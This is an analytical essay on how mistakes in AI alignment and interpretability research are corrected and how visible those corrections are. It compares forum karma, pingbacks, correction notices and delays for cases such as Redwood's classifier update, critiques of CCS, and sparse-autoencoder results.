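The review also lets authors report what became of their work. Redwood had published a method called causal scrubbing, which tests an explanation of how a language model does something. Researchers replace the activations that should not matter if the explanation is right, then check whether the model performs as well as before. In a self-review on the Alignment Forum, one of the method's creators wrote that its main contribution had been negative results about interpretability, and that he was glad these had led the team to abandon such work a few months later. He also thought the method had influenced few other researchers, partly because they have little incentive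 to use a method that makes their explanations look bad.

One reviewer spent about eight hours writing a review of Burns's forum post on CCS. The review gathered the main objections from several later papers and posts, which readers would previously have had to find one by one. The reviewer judged that CCS did not look especially promising in hindsight, but still rated the post highly for introducing many people to the problem. The post finished 50th, the last place that LessWrong celebrates with special artwork.

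LessWrong reviews posts a year or so after they are published, which may be too soon to judge some research. One researcher, reviewing their own early post on sparse autoencoders, predicted that they would probably be "a pretty central method" in interpretability for the foreseeable future, while joking that the future was not very foreseeable. When DeepMind's team reported its negative results on sparse autoencoders in March 2025, LessWrong had already finished reviewing posts from 2022, and it reviews each year's posts only once.

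### A contest for the best posts

The review is designed to find good posts, which limits its use for finding bad ones. People may simply not nominate a popular post that turns out to be worthless, so nobody has to explain what was wrong with it. One commenter on *Are we full of bullshit?* proposed an "anti-review" to identify posts that many people had loved but were false or badly confused, though they expected the social dynamics to be even worse. Someone replied that anyone can already find such posts by comparing the most upvoted posts with the review's results. That comparison shows which posts fell out of favour, but it can't separate those that were wrong from those that were merely topical.

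Another commenter noticed a perverse incentive. A post needs at least one review to reach the final vote, so a critic who writes the first review helps the post advance. The critic could wait for someone else to praise the post first, but that is inconvenient. The commenter suggested that critical reviews should not count towards the requirement.

LessWrong does reward critics with visibility. If a critical review reaches 10 karma, the site displays the review whenever it features the post as one of the year's best. A leading candidate in the review of 2023's posts was about AI control, the study of how to use AI systems safely even if they may be trying to cause harm. LessWrong's list of best posts highlights a dissenting review beside that post.

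Corrections are also eligible for the review, though they may not rank well. Redwood's update on its injury classifier ranked 142nd of the 161 posts with a positive score. Voters were asked to reward important intellectual contributions, and an honest account of a disappointing project may not seem like one.

### No duty to answer

No forum rule requires an author to reply to criticism or to change a post after conceding a point. The analyst who misdescribed METR's 80% time horizon, for example, left the mistake in the post. Most machine-learning conferences don't require more of academic authors, but when an author revises a paper on arXiv, the earlier version stays available.

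Some people also change their minds without saying so. In *Wei Dai's Shortform*, a collection of short notes on LessWrong, Dai argues that some early AI safety researchers paid too little attention to the possibility that alignment can't be solved in time without a long pause in AI development. He says some of them now support a pause but never publicly acknowledged their earlier mistake, which makes them partly responsible when others repeat it. He thinks a recent essay by the philosopher Will MacAskill does so.

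This is Dai's judgement, and it would be hard to verify. He accuses people of emphasising something too little, which is even less precise than the disputed claims about value specification. A researcher could reply that the possibility had always been obvious but was not the subject of their work.

Vague claims are hard to refute in academic papers too. Schaeffer and colleagues quote the security researcher Nicholas Carlini on InstaHide, a method meant to keep training data private. He complained that its inventors had called it private without defining the term, so no attack could count as breaking it. InstaHide had nevertheless just won second place in a Bell Labs research prize.

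### Funders, employers and friends

Alignment is a small field in which critics may depend on the same funders and employers as the people they criticise. The 2023 critique of Redwood estimated that Open Philanthropy had provided about $20 million of the roughly $21 million Redwood had received. A researcher who hopes for a grant from Open Philanthropy might hesitate to criticise work it has funded.

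There is little first-hand evidence that this keeps people quiet. A commenter under *Richard Ngo's Shortform* wrote that some people in the effective altruism community, which overlaps with the alignment field, would hesitate to point out a conflict of interest in public because others might see them as troublemakers. The comment is one person's impression about conflicts of interest, not scientific mistakes, and it doesn't show that any funder or employer has punished a critic.

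In at least one case, an organisation helped researchers examine its own work. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* thanks Redwood for supplying its code, teaching materials and computing resources, which the researchers used to show that a false explanation can pass Redwood's test. Suppose a model's losses on two inputs are 1 and 3, and replacing activations changes them to 3 and 1. The average is still 2, so the test finds no change, even though the model now behaves differently on both inputs.

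Redwood's help is encouraging, but finding the limits of a technique is one of the least threatening kinds of criticism. A critic who argued that an organisation should lose its funding might get a different reception. People who decided against publishing such criticism mostly left no record, so one generous response can't show how common the fear of publishing it is.

### Refutations at machine-learning conferences

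Unlike most forum posts, conference papers are reviewed before publication. But if reviewers miss a mistake, critics have few official places to report it. Schaeffer and colleagues describe how this can delay a correction for years. One well-known refutation, published in 2021, re-examined more than 16 prominent papers on deep reinforcement learning, some of them six years old. It concluded that many of the algorithms were not the improvements their inventors had claimed. By then, other researchers had spent a lot of time building on them.

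The refutation won an award, so conferences do sometimes publish and honour such work. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, though, critical papers have a harder time in review. Many reviewers don't care about the work under criticism, and a few have personal ties to it. One researcher avoided conferences and submitted his critique to *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, a journal that explicitly invites reproducibility studies, and still had to argue forcefully with indifferent reviewers.

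Public comments during review don't guarantee correction either. Schaeffer reported that a paper under review for ICLR 2025 had intentionally suppressed evidence against its claims. The area chair, who supervises a group of reviewers, rejected the paper, but someone overruled the decision, and ICLR accepted it and selected it for special attention. This is Schaeffer's own account, and Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that each of their anecdotes probably has two sides.

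Several earlier projects tried to make room for corrections. A reproducibility challenge linked to ICLR 2018 grew into a separate conference. In 2020, ICML and NeurIPS hosted the ML Retrospectives workshops, where authors could discuss their old papers and correct mistakes in them. These workshops are the closest academic equivalent of the self-reviews on LessWrong. These venues carry less prestige than the main conferences, and most focus mainly on reproducibility, but a reproducible result may still not support its authors' conclusion.

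The proposed "Refutations and Critiques" track would put such work in the main conferences. Reviewers would judge whether a critique is rigorous, concerns something central to the original paper, and helps future research. The criticised authors could respond, and the conference would link the critique to the original. Schaeffer and colleagues cite NeurIPS as a precedent, because it created a track for datasets and benchmarks when its ordinary reviewing standards did not suit that kind of work.

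A refutation may itself be wrong. In one case, researchers claimed that a defence against adversarial examples did not work, then found errors in their own experiments and revised the claim. A conference that published critiques would therefore also need a way to correct them.

Schaeffer and colleagues dislike the informal alternative, which they call "digital frontier justice". They argue that on blogs and social media, a debate can be decided by who has more followers, and an unfair accusation can damage a good researcher. Researchers who publish a flawed paper also have an advantage, because their work has passed peer review and the criticism has not. They can deny the problem until people lose interest.

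This describes Twitter better than the Alignment Forum. Roger and Burns discussed only details of method, and anyone can still read their exchange under the post. But LessWrong's karma system favours popular authors, and no independent reviewer judged the points on which the two still disagreed. A conference track would provide an independent judgment, but only after months, whereas Kenton's team revised its debate paper within days.

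### A peer-reviewed journal for alignment

The Alignment Journal is meant to combine careful review with some of the speed of the forums. In 2026 it began inviting selected authors to submit papers, and it plans to open submissions to everyone some time in October. Its founders have proposed paying reviewers about $500 to $2,000 for each paper. For every accepted paper, a reviewer will write a public summary of its strengths and weaknesses, to appear beside the abstract. If the authors can't accept the wording, they may withdraw the paper, and neither it nor the summary will be published.

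The journal says it would like more negative results, including impossibility theorems, counterexamples to claimed guarantees, refutations of published work, and failed attempts to formalise an idea where the authors can explain the failure. It also requires authors to state serious caveats prominently, for example in the abstract. Redwood's conference paper might have needed a franker abstract to meet that standard.

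Much of the work in the earlier sections would still fall outside the journal's scope. The journal seeks claims that would remain significant without any particular model, dataset or benchmark. Gillen and Harwood's counterexample would qualify, as would Barnes and Christiano's analysis of obfuscated arguments. But the journal expects to reject reports of what researchers found inside a model unless they include a formal claim about what such findings can establish. DeepMind's test of sparse autoencoders on harmful requests would probably fail this requirement, so results like it will still have to be published on forums or at conferences.

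Alignment Journal has not published a policy on correcting or retracting its papers. In its announcement, it promises a permanent version of record, defined as the "definitive, unchanging form of the work". An earlier post lists the policies still under discussion, including conflicts of interest and appeals, but does not mention corrections. The journal could keep the version of record unchanged and still correct errors by publishing a linked notice, as established journals do. Until it adopts such a procedure, arXiv would give authors a clearer way to report mistakes they find after publication.

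### What admitting a mistake costs

Authors may keep quiet about their mistakes because they expect that admitting them would damage their reputation. The best evidence on whether they are right comes from outside alignment. Fetterman and Sassenberg (2015), in *The Reputational Consequences of Failed Replications and Wrongness Admission among Scientists*, asked 281 published scientists about hypothetical scenarios in which other researchers had repeated a scientist's study and not obtained the same result.

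Fetterman and Sassenberg concluded that scientists overestimate how much a failed replication would harm their reputation. They also found that admitting to being wrong about the finding did less harm than not admitting it. This suggests that an author whose result has publicly failed to replicate would usually do better to admit the error.

*The Reproducibility Movement in Psychology* is more cautious about such evidence. It describes a study, apparently the same one, in which researchers imagined that either one of their own findings or someone else's had failed to replicate. They expected more damage to themselves than to the other person. If the conclusion that researchers overestimate the damage rests on this difference, it is uncertain, because they may be overestimating the damage to themselves or underestimating the damage to others. Either way, their fear could discourage them from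 admitting mistakes.

The same paper cites research suggesting that the fear may be justified. In one study, people in the United States imagined a researcher who had published an interesting result. They rated the researcher first with only that information, again after learning that someone had replicated the result, and again after learning that someone had failed to replicate it. The participants were members of the public, however, and had no influence over the researcher's next job or grant.

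These findings apply only partly to alignment. The scenarios concern experiments that someone else has tried to replicate, whereas many alignment claims are forecasts, arguments or research plans. Alignment is also a small field where people know each other, so readers may judge an admission by what they already think of the person making it. The warm response to Redwood's update fits Fetterman and Sassenberg's result, but people who thought less of Redwood because of the update had little reason to comment.

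The studies also start from a failure that has already become public. When only the author knows about a bug or a failed run, admitting it has an immediate downside, while staying silent has none unless somebody finds out. Fetterman and Sassenberg compared admitting an exposed error with refusing to admit it, so their result is weak evidence about whether authors should expect to benefit from revealing errors nobody else has found.

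### Claims that disappear without a correction

Nobody knows how many alignment claims researchers have quietly dropped. A researcher may stop citing an old post, move to another subject or leave the field, and none of these leaves a record that others can count. A list of public corrections therefore can't show how often researchers correct their mistakes. Twenty corrections could be 80% of 25 mistaken claims or 5% of 400.

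Correction counts are hard to compare between forums and conferences. Forum authors may publish more corrections because they are more willing to admit mistakes, or because posts that skip peer review contain more mistakes. The speed of correction is also hard to measure. The record leaves out flaws that nobody has noticed yet, so the average delay among known corrections understates how long flaws take to correct.

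To estimate how often authors correct their mistakes, researchers would have to choose the claims before knowing whether they were wrong or had been corrected. They could draw 100 at random from the most upvoted alignment posts of a past year and have independent experts decide whether each main claim still holds. Suppose 20 were wrong and the authors had publicly corrected 5 of those. The estimated correction rate would be 25%, with a standard error of about 10 percentage points. Researchers could fairly compare this with the rate for conference papers if the experts looked equally hard for mistakes in both. They would also have to count claims too vague to test as a separate group, because otherwise authors who made only vague claims would seem to have made no mistakes.

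## How visible corrections are beside the original claims

A correction helps only the readers who find out about it. Someone who read Redwood's announcement in 2022 and never went back to it may still think adversarial training made the injury classifier much more reliable, although Redwood corrected that impression publicly and in detail.

A correction's visibility has at least four parts: how many votes or readers it gets, how often later work cites it, how soon it appears, and whether the original carries a notice about it. The first two are meaningful only when compared with the original's figures, and all four can be misleading.

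### What a vote total leaves out

LessWrong displays a score beside each post but no count of readers, so people usually use votes to estimate readership. A score also reflects approval, so two posts with equal scores may have had very different numbers of readers.

Scores from different years are hard to compare because the site has changed size. Users published 1,703 posts in 2018, 4,506 in 2021 and 5,330 in 2022, according to *Voting Results for the 2022 Review*. *Voting Results for the 2023 Review* gives 6,264 for 2023. If a larger site has more voters, a correction published years after the original will look more popular than it was. But more posts also compete for readers, which would lower the correction's score, and we can't tell from the number of posts which effect is stronger.

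A post's score also depends on its age. Collin Burns's forum post about contrast-consistent search (CCS) had 132 points after five days and 240 about a year later, when LessWrong users were reviewing the posts of 2022. The scores of old posts change much less. A popular essay from August 2023 that criticised interpretability research had 331 points in November 2025 and 337 in August 2026. Anyone who compares a week-old correction with a year-old original will therefore underrate the correction.

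Posts that appear on both LessWrong and the Alignment Forum have a separate score on each site. The Farquhar team's post about its critique of CCS had 149 points on LessWrong in August 2026, but Varma's Alignment Forum profile shows 83. Redwood's update had 143 on LessWrong and 57 on the Alignment Forum. Comparing one post's LessWrong score with another's Alignment Forum score could give a result that is wrong by a factor of two or more.

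### What a citation count leaves out

The forums' closest equivalent to a citation is a pingback, a record that one page links to another. *2022 (and All Time) Posts by Pingback Count* introduces a spreadsheet of pingbacks for 2022 posts. Burns's post had 17, all from other authors. The posts that linked to it had an average of 94 karma, so many were fairly prominent.

Links to a post don't always mean that other people were interested in it. One post in the spreadsheet, an essay on the virtue of resolve, has 9 karma and 28 pingbacks, all from the author's own writing. Links from other people can also overstate influence. Redwood's post on causal scrubbing had 31 pingbacks from other authors and was among the 15 most linked posts of its year, but one of the method's creators later wrote that it had influenced few researchers.

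By November 2025, 11 posts linked to dmz's update for Redwood. One was the original announcement, which links to the update in its notice. Another was the list of results from LessWrong's annual review, which links to every post that did well enough. Neither is evidence that a later researcher used the correction. A third was a funder's list of technical research it wanted to support. That is more promising, but the link alone doesn't show what the funder took from the update.

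A further problem with citation counts is that critics have to cite the work they criticise. Each paper that finds a fault in CCS adds one to the count for Burns and colleagues, and a widely discussed refutation could raise that count more than an unread one would. Researchers also rarely specify which version of a paper they read. A new citation of Alex Turner's paper on power-seeking may come from someone who has read the caveats in its later versions or from someone who knows only the title.

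### What the delay and the notice leave out

The time between the publication of a claim and its correction is easy to measure, but even a short delay can be too long if most people read the claim as soon as it comes out. Burns's post received 55% of its eventual 240 points in its first five days. If readers arrived at the same rate as votes, more than half of them would have missed a correction published a week later unless they returned to the page.

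A correction notice on the original reaches people who open it after the correction. These notices differ in position and clarity, so it isn't enough to record only whether one exists. Redwood put its notice at the very top of its announcement, where it is hard to miss. METR's notice about its time horizons is a single line in an update log.

LessWrong also gives a weak form of notice automatically by listing, beneath each post, other posts that link to it, with the highest scores first. A correction that links to the original should appear there even if the original author does nothing. In November 2025 the list under Redwood's update showed five posts and hid the other six behind a button, so a correction with few votes might not be visible at first. The list gives only titles and scores, so a reader would have to guess from the title that an entry is a correction.

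### Six pairs compared

The table compares original claims with later revisions. Scores are LessWrong karma, and blank cells mark missing figures. Conference papers have no karma, so the score for Burns and colleagues is from Burns's forum post, and the score for Farquhar and colleagues is from their own forum post.

| Original | Score | Revision | Score | Delay | Notice on the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
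| Redwood's announcement, 2022 | 142 | dmz, September 2022 | 143 | under 9 months | Two, one of them at the top |
| Burns and colleagues, December 2022 | 240 | *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, March 2023 | | 3 months | None at the top of the forum post |
| Burns and colleagues, December 2022 | 240 | Farquhar and colleagues, December 2023 | 149 | 12 months | None at the top of the forum post |
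| Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity*, 2023 | | Smith and colleagues, March 2025 | 117 | over a year | |
| METR's first estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, 20 February 2026 | | METR's corrected estimate, 3 March 2026 | | 11 days | One line in an update log |
| Turner's power-seeking paper, 2019 | | Turner and Tadepalli, 2022 | | about 3 years | Caveats in later versions |

The scores date from November 2025 for Redwood's posts, about a year after publication for Burns's, August 2026 for the post by Farquhar's team and June 2026 for DeepMind's. The revisions also differ in kind. Redwood and METR corrected themselves, Farquhar's team refuted someone else's interpretation, and DeepMind reported a negative result that did not overturn Anthropic's measurements.

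### Redwood's update did as well as the announcement

Redwood's two posts are the easiest pair to compare, since the same organisation published both on the same site in the same year. Their scores differ by one point, which is negligible. The original drew 29 comments and the update 12, but some of the comments on the original raised objections that the update answered.

There is also no clear difference in how often other posts link to the two posts. The announcement had at most 11 pingbacks at the time of the spreadsheet, since it isn't among the 99 most linked posts of 2022 listed there, the last of which had 11. The update reached 11 about two years later.

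By one measure, the update has lasted better than the announcement. It came 142nd in LessWrong's review of 2022, while the announcement is not on the list of 161 posts with a positive score. Voters may have disliked the announcement, but it is at least as likely that nobody nominated or reviewed it. Users had little reason to nominate a post whose authors had already told people to read another one.

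Equal scores don't prove that the update reached everyone who had read the announcement. Comments show that some readers voted for the update because they admired its candour, and they may never have seen the announcement. Redwood also did more than most authors in the table to make its correction visible.

### Working through the CCS pair

Burns and colleagues put their paper on arXiv on 7 December 2022. Farquhar's team published its critique as a forum post twelve months later, on 18 December 2023. The critique scored 149 points, about 62% of the 240 points for Burns's post.

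The ratio probably favors the critique slightly, because the critique had more than two and a half years to collect votes, compared with about one year for Burns's post. Old posts gain votes slowly, so adjusting for the difference would likely change the ratio only a little.

The scores don't show that 38% of the people who read Burns's post missed the critique, because they don't measure how many people read both. If 1,000 people read the post and 620 read the critique, the number who missed the critique could range from 380, if all 620 had also read the post, to 1,000, if none of them had. Finding the actual share would require following individual readers, which public vote totals don't allow.

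Fabien Roger's reanalysis came much sooner, about three months after the paper. The list of pingbacks beneath *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* includes six different posts, about a third of the 17 pingbacks for Burns's post. The list has 14 entries, but six are comments, and two of the posts appear twice because they were also on the Effective Altruism Forum. The comparison is rough because the spreadsheet may have counted pingbacks differently, but Roger's post also had years longer to collect them.

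A commenter on the long review of Burns's post suggested three reasons the original had spread so fast. It came out soon after a much-discussed report on getting AI systems to reveal what they know. Interpretability was arguably the leading research direction at the time. The method also expressed truth as a formula, which appealed to people who hoped that ideas about clear thinking would help with alignment. A critique published a year later could not benefit from the same timing.

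Another reader in that discussion thought that people had dramatically overrated the paper's experiments, and that the misconceptions had lasted longer than for other popular work because the paper's ideas were good. If so, the misconceptions would be hard to correct, because people would have good reason to keep recommending the paper for its ideas, and each recommendation would also send new readers to the experiments. This is only one person's impression, but the citation counts are consistent with it.

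### Where a reader of the CCS paper would find a warning

The work of Burns and colleagues is available in at least three places, and the corrections are more visible in some than in others.

The paper has been revised once on arXiv, on 2 March 2024. That revision must have added the corrected histogram caption that Burns had promised Roger almost a year earlier. Until then, only readers of the conference version could tell from the caption that the histogram showed training data. arXiv shows the date of the revision above the abstract, but not what changed.

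The paper by Burns and colleagues has a page on the website of ICLR, the conference that accepted it. Only the title, authors and keywords appear above the abstract, and nothing there points to the later criticism. This is normal for machine-learning conferences.

Burns's forum post, *How “Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision” Fits Into a Broader Alignment Scheme*, also opens without a notice. But the long review that gathers the objections is a comment below it, and links to Roger's post. The review had 57 points in August 2026, a high score for a comment. Readers of the post will get a good account of what went wrong only if they read the comments.

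Burns had publicly conceded most of Roger's points, so he was not hiding anything. Authors have no duty to advertise other people's refutations, particularly while part of the dispute is unresolved. But a newcomer who finds the paper through a search engine will not see the criticism without looking for it, and may not know there is any.

### A negative result that outscored the team's earlier posts

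DeepMind's negative result on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) has no good match in the table, because Anthropic published its papers on its own website and no comparable score is available for them. The closest substitute is a 2022 interim report on an early attempt to find a model's concepts with SAEs. The interim report had 126 points, and the negative result had 117, about 93% as many. Different teams wrote the two posts, more than two years apart.

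*GDM Interp Progress Updates*, a LessWrong page that collects posts by DeepMind's interpretability team, listed 11 posts in June 2026. The negative result had the second-highest score of these. The team's first progress update, which reported a mix of small findings, had 73 points for the summary and 80 for the full version.

The team's announcements of two new SAE designs are not on that page, but Varma's profile lists their scores on the Alignment Forum's scale, 39 and 33. The two versions of the first progress update scored 36 and 40 on that scale, about half their LessWrong scores. At that ratio, the announcements would have scored roughly 65 to 80 on LessWrong, and the negative result would have scored about 50% more than the higher-scoring announcement. The conversion is crude, but it gives no sign that forum readers prefer good news from this team.

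LessWrong's staff promoted the post to the site's curated list, which the site recommends to its users. In a note in the comment thread where Marks disputed the choice of task, they praised the post for reporting negative results and for being well calibrated about how far the team had changed its mind. Some of the post's 117 points probably came from readers who found it through that list. Most corrections don't get an editor's recommendation, so this score is a poor guide to how corrections usually score.

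Forum votes are also weak evidence about people who learned of SAEs elsewhere. A student who reads *Towards Monosemanticity* on Anthropic's website may never visit LessWrong. For such readers, it matters much more whether the original page, or a later paper they are likely to read, mentions the negative results.

### Replacing a number and restating a claim

METR corrected its estimate for Opus 4.6 after 11 days, the shortest delay in the table. The same mistake had affected figures published in January, which went uncorrected for more than a month. Visitors to METR's live chart now see the right number, but they can easily miss that it changed.

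Turner's change of mind instead appeared in a 2022 post, *Reward is not the optimization target*. He argued that a network need not adopt its reward as a goal, which also undermines the use of his earlier theorem as a forecast. The post had 341 points and 46 pingbacks from other authors, and it came fifth in LessWrong's review of that year, 137 places above Redwood's update.

One likely reason is that Turner stated a general claim about machine learning, which is useful to people who have never heard of his power-seeking paper, while Redwood's update mainly interests people who know the injury classifier. Turner was also already well known on the site, so the framing can't explain the whole difference. Although his post was popular, its title doesn't mention the theorem, so someone could agree with every word without realizing that it corrects the earlier paper, and go on citing that paper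 as a forecast.

### Findings that never reach the people who need them

Some relevant results appear where people studying the original claim are unlikely to look. A commenter on DeepMind's update described experiments from 2023 in which linear probes classified well but often relied on spurious correlations, and their directions were not useful for steering a model. The simpler method of subtracting one class's average activations from the other's worked better for steering. The commenter's team had written a forum post about this, but in the academic literature the comparison appeared only as one figure in a long paper on another subject. In hindsight, the commenter thought it should have been its own paper. SAEs were just becoming popular, and a prominent result about strong baselines might have saved other teams some work.

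Discussions also get split between websites. On X (formerly Twitter), Marks questioned what DeepMind's experiment had tested. Forum readers can see the exchange only because he copied it into the comments. The researcher who found that a rival method had been compared with a badly tuned baseline reported this only on Twitter and left no copy for readers of the paper.

None of the four measures captures these cases well. Comparing votes or links requires a known pair of pages, and here the second page either doesn't exist or doesn't refer to the first.

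### What three ratios can support

Only three pairs have LessWrong karma figures for both the original and the correction. The correction's karma divided by the original's is 1.01 for Redwood, 0.62 for Burns and the DeepMind critique, and 0.93 for the early SAE report and the later negative result. The geometric mean of these ratios is 0.83. Even if these pairs were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.44 to 1.6, so corrections in general could get anywhere from less than half the karma of the originals to about 60% more.

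The pairs were not a random sample. All three revisions are well known, and a correction that nobody noticed is unlikely to appear in any list of examples, so the average is probably too high. The pairs show that a correction on a forum can be as visible as the original claim, but not how often that happens, and they provide almost no evidence about academic papers.

A better study would begin with a complete list of corrections, including obscure ones. Researchers could search the forums for correction notices and posts that withdraw earlier claims, add the revision notes and withdrawals on arXiv, and draw 100 cases at random. For each pair of forum posts, they would record both scores at the same age, such as twelve months after publication, and divide each by the median score for posts from the same month. For example, an original might have 100 points in a month when the median is 20,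 and its correction 90 points in a month when the median is 30. The correction has 0.9 times the original's points, but the original scored 5 times its median and the correction 3 times, which gives an adjusted ratio of 0.6.

Using 100 pairs would give a much more precise average than using three. If individual ratios typically differed from the average by a factor of 2.7 in either direction, the estimated average would be accurate to within about 22%.

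Measuring how a correction affects citations requires a comparison group, because most papers are cited less as they age. Suppose a paper received 20 citations in the year before its correction and 12 in the year after. If similar papers without corrections fell from 20 to 13, the correction would account for only one of the eight lost citations. Researchers would also have to read the citing papers, because citation counts don't show whether those papers mention the correction. If 25 papers relied on the corrected claim and only 5 mentioned the correction, 80% would have repeated the old version without a warning.

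With the authors' permission, a forum could test the effect of notices by putting them at the top of a random half of its corrected posts immediately and the other half six months later. If new posts during those six months repeated the old claims from the first half less often than those from the second, the notices would be the likely cause.
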